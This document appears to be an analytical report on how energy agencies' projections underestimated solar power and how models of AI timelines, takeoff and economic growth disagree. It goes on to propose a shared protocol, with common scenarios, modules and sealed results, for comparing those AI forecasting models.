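Apart from learning rates, which a team can set too high as easily as too low, nearly all these choices lower projections of solar power. Way and colleagues make this point about floor costs and growth limits, which can only make solar more expensive or scarcer in a model than it would be without them. Combining models that all contain such limits doesn't cancel the error.

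### Whether a conditional scenario can be wrong

The IEA's defense is that its scenarios aren't forecasts. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, stressed this again when presenting the 2025 Outlook, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. In the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the agency says it publishes several scenarios because there is no single storyline about the future of energy.

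This defense is valid but limited. Governments kept adding to their plans, so a low Stated Policies projection doesn't by itself prove the model wrong. If governments strengthen their policies every year, one would expect even twenty low projections in a row.

There is also good evidence that policy mattered. Creutzig and colleagues found that support aimed specifically at solar had been crucial to its growth. In 2022 the IEA forecast 76% more renewable growth than it had two years earlier. Gabbatiss (2022) reports in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* that the new forecast took account of many new policies.

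The models also projected costs that were too high, and the assumption of frozen policy can't be the whole explanation. Under Wright's law, stronger policy does lower costs, because it leads to more construction. But Way and colleagues charted only past projections from scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technological progress, and those projected costs were still far above the actual ones. They also compared current IEA and IAM cost projections with their own forecasts for a future in which solar grows very slowly. The IEA and IAM costs were still higher, though nobody can yet check which are right.

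According to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021), the IEA made a major change to its assumed cost of financing wind and solar in its 2020 Outlook, which significantly raised its projections. Some of that correction may also reflect policy, because lenders are willing to charge less when prices are guaranteed.

The defense doesn't cover the *Renewables* reports, since they are forecasts. In May 2020 the agency forecast how much renewable capacity the world would add in 2021, and a year later it raised that figure by nearly 40%. It had overestimated the damage from the pandemic.

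Errors in policy and cost assumptions both contributed, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each did. The IEA could find out by rerunning its old models with the policies governments later adopted. Outsiders would struggle to do this. In pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), a critic complained that nobody outside the agency could see how the model worked.

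### The 2025 and 2026 projections

The newest projections start from a much higher level, but most are still nearly flat. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that additions in the 2025 Outlook average 540 GW a year to 2035 under Current Policies, which counts only measures already in place, and 650 GW under Stated Policies. *Renewables 2026* forecasts about 3,600 GW over the six years from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That is about 600 GW a year, almost the same as the 605 GW added in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

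The solar market has weakened, so another flat projection can't be dismissed just because the earlier ones in Hoekstra's chart were wrong. China installed nearly 370 GW in 2025, partly because developers hurried to finish before the government replaced fixed tariffs with auctions. In the first nine months of 2026, its new installations were 55% lower than a year earlier, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). The IEA expects the world's additions of all renewables to fall by 11% in 2026, largely because of the decline in China. More than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money.

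Extending the recent trend would now project too much solar power. If annual additions had grown 35% from 553 GW in 2024, they would have reached about 750 GW in 2025, but they reached 605 GW. Growth of 35% a year from 2025 would mean adding 2,700 GW in 2030, about as much as the world had installed in total up to 2025. At the average output of today's panels, that year's additions would generate about 9% as much electricity as the world produced from all sources in 2025. To make room for that every year, demand would have to grow, or existing power stations close, very quickly.

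Growth of this kind normally follows an S-curve, fast at first and slower as the market fills up. Even the fastest scenario in Way and colleagues' study has solar growing somewhat below its long-run rate for about a decade and then slowing to 2% a year. It is hard to tell a temporary dip in growth from the upper bend of the curve. China's change of tariffs is a good reason to expect low additions for a year or two, but it is weak evidence about 2035. The IEA has corrected the level of its projections, and it will take several more years of data to tell whether the flat line is right.

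### Why scoring found what comparison missed

Every AMPERE projection had solar costs falling by less than 6% a year, so comparing the results would have reassured the teams. A team that projected a 15% annual decline would have been an extreme outlier, and its members would probably have searched their model for a mistake. Creutzig writes in Carbon Brief that researchers often use the IEA's scenarios to calibrate the scenarios that go to the IPCC, so the IEA's scenarios weren't an independent check on the IAMs either.

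A wider comparison would have revealed disagreement, because scenarios from outside the IPCC set had several times as much solar power as those in it. But it couldn't have shown which group was closer to the truth. A reader might reasonably have dismissed the high scenarios as the work of companies that sell solar panels.

Actual costs could have shown early on whether solar was getting cheaper faster than the models assumed. The AMPERE projections started in 2010, and the teams reported them in 2014. At the decade's average rate of decline, costs would have fallen by almost half in those four years, compared with 22% at a decline of 6% a year. Organizers of long-range comparisons can start scoring projections well before 2050, because data on costs and yearly additions are available within a year or two.

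Solar grows by multiplication, so it makes sense to score the ratio of projected to actual values, for example with

$$e = \ln\frac{\text{projected}}{\text{actual}}.$$

A projection that is half the actual value then counts as much as one that is double. The average of $e$ over many editions shows whether the projections tend to be too high or too low. But consecutive editions cover many of the same years, so ten low projections in a row are much weaker evidence of bias than ten independent ones.

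The score also needs a simple benchmark, like the naive models in the epidemic hubs. PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* reports that additions rose by 23% in 2020, to almost 135 GW. An analyst who assumed additions would stay at that level would have been too low by a factor of 4.5 in 2025. One who assumed 23% growth every year would have projected 380 GW, too low by a factor of 1.6. A detailed model that isn't more accurate than the second analyst over many years adds little to a projection of solar capacity, even if it is useful for other questions.

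Way and colleagues' forecasting method had passed a much larger test of this kind. Researchers applied it to past data on 50 technologies, using only what was known at each starting date, and made about 6,000 cost forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. But those forecasts used actual later deployment as an input, so they tested predictions of solar's cost for a given amount of construction, not of how much would be built. The intervals are also very wide. In the fast scenario, the interval for solar power in 2050 runs from roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

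Organizers should choose what to score before they know the outcomes. Solar is a famous example because the projections missed it so badly, so a score based on solar alone would make energy models look worse than they are. It could also lead modelers to lower their cost projections for every new technology. The learning rate that would have corrected the solar projections would have been badly wrong for carbon capture and storage, whose cost hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and for nuclear power, which has become more expensive.

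## How far models of AI futures disagree, and why

Falling prices eventually showed that the energy models had been wrong about solar power. Models of AI's future are only a few years old, and most of their results are for years that haven't happened yet. Each team also picked its own inputs, milestones and units. When two results differ, the teams may have defined the result differently, used different inputs, or built different mechanisms into their models.

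### The main models

Several current models borrow from one that Tom Davidson built in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces it to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and to an economic model of automation by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In Davidson's model, chips and software improve as AI takes over research tasks, which lets AI take over more tasks. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. The median takeoff lasted 3.6 years, and the median date for full automation was 2045. With newer data on computing power and software, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

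The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the brain estimate with a measured trend. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, meaning the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Model extends this trend to a milestone called Automated Coder, when AI could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. It uses forecasts of computing power and research staff to calculate how quickly AI reaches that point. In the model, AI then takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves without human researchers. The model gives dates for these milestones but no figure for economic growth.

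GATE, a model that Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built at the research institute Epoch AI, covers the whole world economy. Investment buys "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and the economy reinvests some of that output in AI. GATE kept the brain-based estimate of how much compute full automation needs. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming to maximize the value of consumption over time.

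Economists more often start from a list of tasks. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes 14 estimates, including Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In his calculation, AI saves 27% of the labor cost of each automated task, and labor is a little over half of total cost. Multiplying these three shares gives a 0.71% gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, after ten years. The calculation doesn't include any effect of AI on the speed of its own development.

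Economists at the OECD use a similar calculation based on task-level savings, exposure and adoption, but add links between industries. Cheaper services in one industry help its customers, while industries that AI barely improves take up a growing share of the economy and slow average growth.

Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing power they need, and AI automates the least demanding tasks first. In one scenario, the ranking has no upper limit, so some tasks always remain for people. In another, AI can do every task within 20 years. Growth then reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

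### From 0.1% to 30%

In AI Frontiers' May 2026 review, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, forecasts of the growth AI will add range from 0.1% to 30% a year. Some of that spread comes from differences in units.

| Estimate | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.71% | Total gain in total factor productivity over ten years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | Added growth in total factor productivity, per year |
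| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points | Added growth in output per worker, per year, in the most exposed countries |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Added growth in output per worker, per year, for ten years after widespread adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | Total growth per year, if AI can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE | 30% | Total world growth per year by 2035, at default settings |

The review describes the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Korinek and Suh's scenario as "25-fold". That figure is 18 divided by 0.71, but Korinek and Suh's 18% is growth in a single year, while Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. If growth without AI is 2%, AI adds 16 points in Korinek and Suh's scenario, so the gap is more than 200-fold. Even the corrected ratio compares productivity with GDP, and an estimate of likely effects with a scenario that has no probability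 attached.

The review also contrasts Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points with OECD models that "barely break" 0.5. The OECD's 2024 range is 0.4 to 0.9 points when expressed as output per worker, the measure Goldman uses, so part of that gap also comes from different definitions. The rest still matters, because even 1.3 points a year would leave US output at least 13% larger after a decade, or more than $4 trillion, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

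GATE's builders don't offer the 30% at the top of the range as a forecast. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, saying that he doesn't personally expect 30% growth over the next ten years. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, vastly more than actual investment that year.

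Potlogea and Ho made three additions to the model to moderate its results. One makes AI developers ignore some of the benefits of their research to others, another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They take this as evidence that fast growth is easier to get than they had thought. It is decent evidence about models of this type, but the first two additions together still left investment at about 15% of world output, far from observed spending, and the researchers couldn't pin down why. That gap needs a better explanation before anyone relies on the model's growth rates.

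### The share of tasks and the gain from each

Some of the remaining gap comes from inputs, mainly how many tasks AI will do, and some comes from how the models turn automated tasks into output. A rough calculation shows that the two sources can't be cleanly separated.

In GATE, AI can supply more and more labor for any task it has automated, but tasks complement each other, so the tasks left to people hold output back. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labor for a share $a$ of tasks, while capital and human workers stay where they are. Output then changes by the factor

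$$\frac{Y_1}{Y_0} = (1-a)^{(1-\alpha)/\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's weight in production and $\rho$ measures how well tasks substitute for each other. GATE's defaults are 0.35 and −0.65, so the exponent is −1 and output doubles when $a$ is one half. Acemoglu's gain is simply proportional to $a$.

| Gain in output | AI does 4.6% of tasks | AI does 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's fixed saving per task | 0.7% | 7.7% |
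| GATE's unlimited AI labor | 4.8% | 100% |

Raising the share of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation adds 7 points, and switching the mechanism while keeping his share adds about 4. Doing both adds 99. Someone who accepts only one of these two parts of the case for explosive growth therefore ends up much closer to Acemoglu than to GATE. If we split the variance of the four results, including his original one, as climate scientists do, the interaction between the two changes would account for 28% of it.

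Acemoglu's share of tasks now looks low. His exposure figure comes from a study done in 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. By the end of 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was over five hours. But better AI doesn't automatically make automation profitable, and firms may take years to reorganize their work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-run forecasts. So people who expect very capable AI can still reject GATE's mechanism, or think it will take much longer to operate.

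A weak point in GATE's mechanism is that $\rho$ never changes. In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommended publication but warned that many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if the relationship between human and AI work changes as AI improves.

### One trend, three dates

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone depend heavily on how fast time horizons grow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the first year included in the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes at a 50% success rate. If $d$ is the doubling time, the wait for a horizon of $H$ minutes is

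$$t = d \log_2\frac{H}{320}.$$

A horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, is almost exactly five doublings away.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

All three dates come from one organization's data and the same straight-line method, but they span almost 18 months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the September date shifts by about nine months across that range.

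The test tasks matter as well. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because its estimates for older AI systems went down and those for recent ones went up. That change alone brings the 167-hour date forward by nearly six months. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the others.

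There are reasonable arguments for both a late and an early starting year. Starting in 2024 leaves few data points. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also argues that the fast pace reflects a temporary surge in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which will slow once such training takes up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. Starting in 2019 gives a longer record but includes systems built very differently from today's.

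So far the faster trend has been more accurate. The three doubling times imply that the horizon would reach 16 hours in April, June and October 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

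One system is a weak test, though, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't yet reliably confirm a 167-hour horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) also describes a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. Lowering the starting point by that much would delay the three dates by one to two months. The slopes changed less. In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, Poleg cites later METR fits with doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

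### How long a horizon is long enough

Extending the line gives a date only if someone decides which horizon corresponds to the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or 100 years. He and his colleagues also prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length.

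These two choices interact. The figures below start from 320 minutes with a doubling time of 131 days. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one.

| Horizon required | Years, constant doubling time | Years, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 years | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The definition of the milestone can move the forecast date by more than three and a half years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than a year and a half if doublings keep getting faster. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching to a constant doubling time delayed the forecast date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

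### One team's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published enough about its model changes to show what shifted its forecasts. Its December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. With median settings and superexponential growth in both models, the date for a closely related milestone moves from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the later one.

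The team attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI that can do only part of the research. The old model ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the early speedup. Including the computing power that experiments need added another year. These changes altered how the model works. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and new parameter values added another. The team says better modeling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

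The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts the other way, bringing Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time most of the change came from inputs. Both forecasters had assumed that horizons doubled every 5.5 months and now chose 4 and 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one, because a new system had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

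In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again. It also specified that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier documentation had implied that forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming none. Two people in the group could therefore have differed by years without disagreeing about the technology.

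Takeoff estimates differ even more in what they measure. Davidson's estimate of 3.6 years starts when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The AI Futures team measures from Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is far beyond the end of Davidson's takeoff. Because the two estimates cover different intervals, comparing them doesn't show which predicts a faster takeoff.

The models also differ in their mechanisms. In *AI 2027*, once AI has taken over the research, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the December model's median case, with improvement coming only from better research taste, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at the *AI 2027* ratio and 45 at the December model's. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and growing computing power speeds up takeoff in all of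 them. GATE practically excludes a runaway improvement in software alone, because software efficiency in the model can't rise that fast unless the entire economy grows by something like 1,000% a year.

### What the models share

Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that could profit from rising AI shares, blame the wide range of economic forecasts partly on economists building each estimate in isolation. But Cunningham's summaries suggest that many of the estimates aren't independent enough. The IMF's estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's framework with nearly the same three numbers: 19.9% exposure, 23% adoption and 27% savings. The European Central Bank also uses his framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the 23% adoption figure. If the right figure were 46%, the estimates that use 23% would all be too low by about half, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.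 The Bank for International Settlements assumed AI's effect on productivity instead of estimating it, taking 1.5 points a year and citing Goldman Sachs and a paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, but the table still lists its result in a separate row.

The takeoff models share an equation. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all treat software progress as semi-endogenous growth, which in its simplest form is

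$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}},$$

where $S$ is software efficiency, $R$ research effort and $\beta$ how quickly improvements get harder to find. Growth slows as software improves unless research effort keeps rising, and AI researchers can make it rise very fast. This is a sensible equation, and using it three times isn't a mistake. But GATE leaves out the supply of training data, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. If a shortage of data holds up progress, both will be too early.

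The people overlap too. GATE's acknowledgments list Korinek, Kokotajlo, Golub and Chad Jones, a co-author of the automation model that Davidson used. They also list Ryan Greenblatt, whose private estimate of how much AI speeds up research later informed Kokotajlo's settings. Cotra's biological anchors underlie Davidson's model and GATE, and she now works at the organization whose measurements anchor the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI wrote *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. Commenting on a draft doesn't make anyone adopt its conclusions, and Korinek and Kokotajlo plainly build different models. Still, the effective number of independent models must be well below the number of published ones, though nobody can calculate it without a record of the models' errors.

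Of the cases of agreement, the one in the August update is the easiest to mistake for independent confirmation. The AI Futures team estimated the date of Automated Coder from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The methods use different data, but each forecaster set the parameters for all three, and all three feed into the same model of computing power and research. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time for the programming speedup partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had already seen those of a simplified version, and it concedes that it may have leaned toward its existing views without noticing. The evidence would be much stronger if three separate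 teams had each used one method, without seeing the others' answers, and arrived at the same date.

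## Designing an intercomparison of AI timeline, takeoff and economic models

A search of research papers, news and the web up to December 2026 found no exercise in which several teams ran their own models of AI's future on the same scenarios. A few projects come close, and other fields offer most of what a full comparison would need.

### The nearest existing exercises

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, giving them all the same three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's summary of the results, reports that all four groups expected almost no extra growth from slow progress and 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress. Even with rapid progress, only people from the AI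 industry expected growth above 4% a year. Since everyone considered the same scenario, much of that gap probably comes from different views of the economy. The survey can't trace the gap much further, because respondents gave judgments rather than equations.

Other groups write scenarios as stories. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The team used its own judgment to reduce the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten typical futures. It also met with other groups in an informal AI Scenarios Network, where the groups criticized each other's work. But stories have no equations, so nobody can rerun them with one assumption changed.

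Some economists have tried to fit the rival estimates into a single model. According to the online magazine ProMarket, Verschuere and Cameron propose one framework for growth, jobs and prices. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns a few assumptions about AI into paths for the US economy to 2030. In its modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year, and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls from 60% to 45%.

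Readers can use such a model to see what they would have to believe to accept each estimate. But all three scenarios use the same equations, and in each one faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce the explosive, research-driven growth found in another 2026 model, which Korinek also co-wrote. None of the settings can represent the view that AI will transform the economy by improving itself.

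Outsiders review individual models, though not always in depth. Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, said he spent about three hours on it and skimmed or skipped some sections. That is normal for an invited comment, but replicating the model would take much longer.

### RAND's call for independent validation

In April 2026 the research institute RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a detailed plan for checking influential AI forecasting models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want these checks to be comparable to those in climate modeling, intelligence forecasting and macroeconomic projection. Independent researchers would replicate models such as Cotra's biological anchors and identify which parameters matter most. Others would build competing models with different structures. "Red teams" would look for conditions in which a forecast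 fails, and someone would keep a record of the assumptions in each leading model. The report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

None of these four priorities involves several teams running the same scenarios. A record of assumptions might show that two models differ in five parameters, but not which of the five accounts for a ten-year gap between their predicted dates. To find that out, someone has to run the models, changing one parameter at a time.

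The RAND study is also inconsistent about how independent current forecasts are. It treats surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and says the evidence for earlier dates is stronger because all three have shifted that way. Elsewhere it says that forecasters rely heavily on a few compute-based frameworks, and that more varied models would help show whether the apparent convergence comes from shared blind spots. The second position is safer, because survey respondents and traders can read the same compute-based models.

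### Four scenarios

The protocol below is a proposal that borrows from model comparisons in climate science, energy, economics and epidemiology. Its numbers are illustrative.

A first phase should be small. A recent precedent is AIMIP, which compares AI systems that simulate the climate (not models of AI's future). According to Ai2, an AI research institute, AIMIP's organizers began with one shared experiment and kept the scope narrow.

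Here, four scenarios cross the growth of computing power with the strength of AI's contribution to AI research.

| | AI makes research 1.5 times as fast | AI makes research 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps doubling every 6 months | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| Doubling time lengthens gradually to 12 months by 2029 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |

The columns show the speed of software research on the day AI reaches Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for the full automation of coding. The Centre for Future Generations' threshold, a threefold speedup, lies between the two settings. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, the low end of an Epoch AI estimate of growth in the computing power used to train leading systems, which Sarma and colleagues cite.

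A team can calculate how much a slowdown in computing delays later progress by comparing Scenario 1 with 3, where AI gives weak help, and Scenario 2 with 4, where it gives strong help. Strong help should make up for part of the slowdown if researchers in the model can improve software without much computing power, and for less of it if they need large experiments.

The scenarios leave out wars, recessions and new regulation. These matter, but each would double the number of scenarios, and few current models could represent them. The protocol should also specify that modelers assume nobody deliberately slows AI development, since forecasters within the AI Futures Project have made different assumptions about this.

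### Three modules joined by handover variables

Few models cover everything from computer chips to wages, so the protocol divides the work into three modules. A timeline model calculates when AI reaches the milestone. A takeoff model starts at that date and calculates how quickly AI improves afterward. An economic model takes a path of AI capability as given and calculates productivity, GDP and the labor share. Energy modelers have long joined models in this way. According to Huntington, Hoffman and Jorgenson linked a model of the whole economy with a detailed model of the energy system in 1977.

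The modules need handover variables, which one module reports and the next accepts as given.

| From | To | Handover variables |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Takeoff | Date of the milestone, computing power and research speed-up on that date |
| Takeoff | Economy | For each year, the share of cognitive tasks AI can do and the cost of having AI do them |
| Economy | Timeline and takeoff | Yearly investment in AI |

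Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five inputs: how many tasks it affects, how widely people use it, how large the gain is per task, how much of its use replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks appear for people. The first depends mostly on what AI can do, so a takeoff model can supply it. The other four depend heavily on firms and workers, so they belong in the economic module.

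Separate modules for AI capability and the economy let economists take part without a model of AI progress. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%. An economist with that view could take the comparison's fastest capability path as given and show which mechanism holds growth back. Without separate modules, a reader might mistake a low growth figure for doubt about AI progress.

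The hardest step is passing results from takeoff models to economic models. Timeline models often measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete, while economic models need a share of all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that no models with validated parameters connect technical capability to wider change, and that even predicting programmers' productivity from AI's coding ability is difficult. The organizers should therefore supply a common conversion between these measures and have each team also run its own. Otherwise, a large disagreement about the conversion could go unnoticed because it isn't part of either module.

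In models such as GATE, economic growth funds investment in more computing power, which in turn raises growth. A team with such a model would run each scenario twice, once with computing power fixed and once with this feedback loop on. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the feedback.

All teams report results in the same units.

| Output | Unit |
|---|---|
| Capability milestone | Month of Automated Coder, at the 10%, 50% and 90% points |
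| Research speed-up | Speed of software research, as a multiple of its speed without AI |
| Productivity | US output per hour, as a percentage above the same model's path without AI |
| GDP | US GDP after inflation, as a percentage above the same path, and growth per year |
| Labor share | Percentage of US national income |

Teams give every figure except the milestone for the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035. Specifying the country avoids a problem in AI Frontiers' chart of published estimates, which compares Epoch AI's figure for world output with McKinsey's for 47 countries. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so they would leave 2035 blank.

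### Own inputs, common inputs and shocks

Each team first runs its model with its own inputs, then runs the four scenarios with common inputs, and finally applies three separate shocks to Scenario 2: the growth of computing power suddenly halves, AI stops contributing to AI research, or firms take twice as long to adopt AI. As with CMIP's sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the shocks don't have to be plausible. That makes eight runs, not counting repeats for feedback or for the teams' own conversions.

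Organizers have to define even a simple shock carefully. If computing power grows fourfold a year and teams are told to "halve the growth", one team might model twofold annual growth, while another cuts the growth rate from 300% to 150%, which is 2.5-fold. After five years, the second team's model would have about three times as much computing power as the first's. An instruction to lengthen the doubling time from 6 to 12 months avoids this ambiguity.

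Suppose three invented models estimate the wait until the milestone. In each, AI gets there after $N$ doublings of effective compute. Computing power contributes $c$ doublings a year and better software contributes $s$, so the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{N}{c+s}.$$

All three models normally have $c = 2$. Models A and B have $s = 1$, but Model C has $s = 2.5$ because AI speeds up research before the milestone is reached. The teams also disagree about $N$.

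| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own $N$ | 12 | 24 | 27 | |
| Wait with own $N$, in years | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait with $N = 18$ in every model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, with $c$ halved | 9.0 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

When each team uses its own inputs, A and B give the dates that are furthest apart, and C's date falls between them. Using the same value of $N$ in all three models removes the whole gap between A and B, so those two teams should argue about how far away the milestone is. C then has the earliest date. Its team had chosen a very distant milestone, which hid how fast research goes in its model.

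The range has halved, but inputs can't be said to have caused half the disagreement, because in C the input and the mechanism partly offset each other. The remaining gap also depends on the value of $N$ the organizers picked. With $N = 24$, the gap would be 2.7 years.

When the growth of computing power is halved, the results of Models A and B diverge again. Software progress also halves in Model B, because researchers there need computing power for their experiments, but continues as before in Model A. The common-input run couldn't have shown this difference, because the two models give the same result as long as computing power grows at its usual rate. The teams can now look for evidence on how much AI companies' research slows when experiments have to wait for chips.

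MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes a real pair that resembles A and B. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, but reached very different conclusions. They would have gotten the same answer if they had used the same inputs.

During a round, teams should correct mistakes but shouldn't replace their models' mechanisms. Schivley and colleagues expected that some electricity models couldn't run every configuration, so they planned to learn which models suited which scenarios. During the project, the teams extended the models until most or all of them shared several important features. That made the electricity comparison cleaner, but similar changes to takeoff models could remove the rival theories that the organizers wanted to compare.

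### Sealed results and a second team

Each team deposits its first results, inputs and code before it sees anyone else's. A team that wants to keep its code private can publish a hash, a short string that is calculated from the files and would change if anyone altered them. When the round ends, the organizers publish the first and final results with a log of revisions, so others can test for herding.

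AI tools are a new source of shared errors among modelers. Language models wrote most of the prose in the RAND study, and Sarma and colleagues say they watched for blind spots that several language models might share. Korinek and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, as a research and writing assistant. If five teams get their code or a "reasonable" parameter from the same system, they could all repeat one error even if they never communicate. The log should record which parts of a model came from an AI system.

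Organizers should assign at least one model to two teams, so that they can see how much the users' choices affect the results. Several public models would make this easy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the parameters of Davidson's model and includes results from a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples. *GATE* has a public sandbox, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets users enter their own predictions about AI into the Korinek model.

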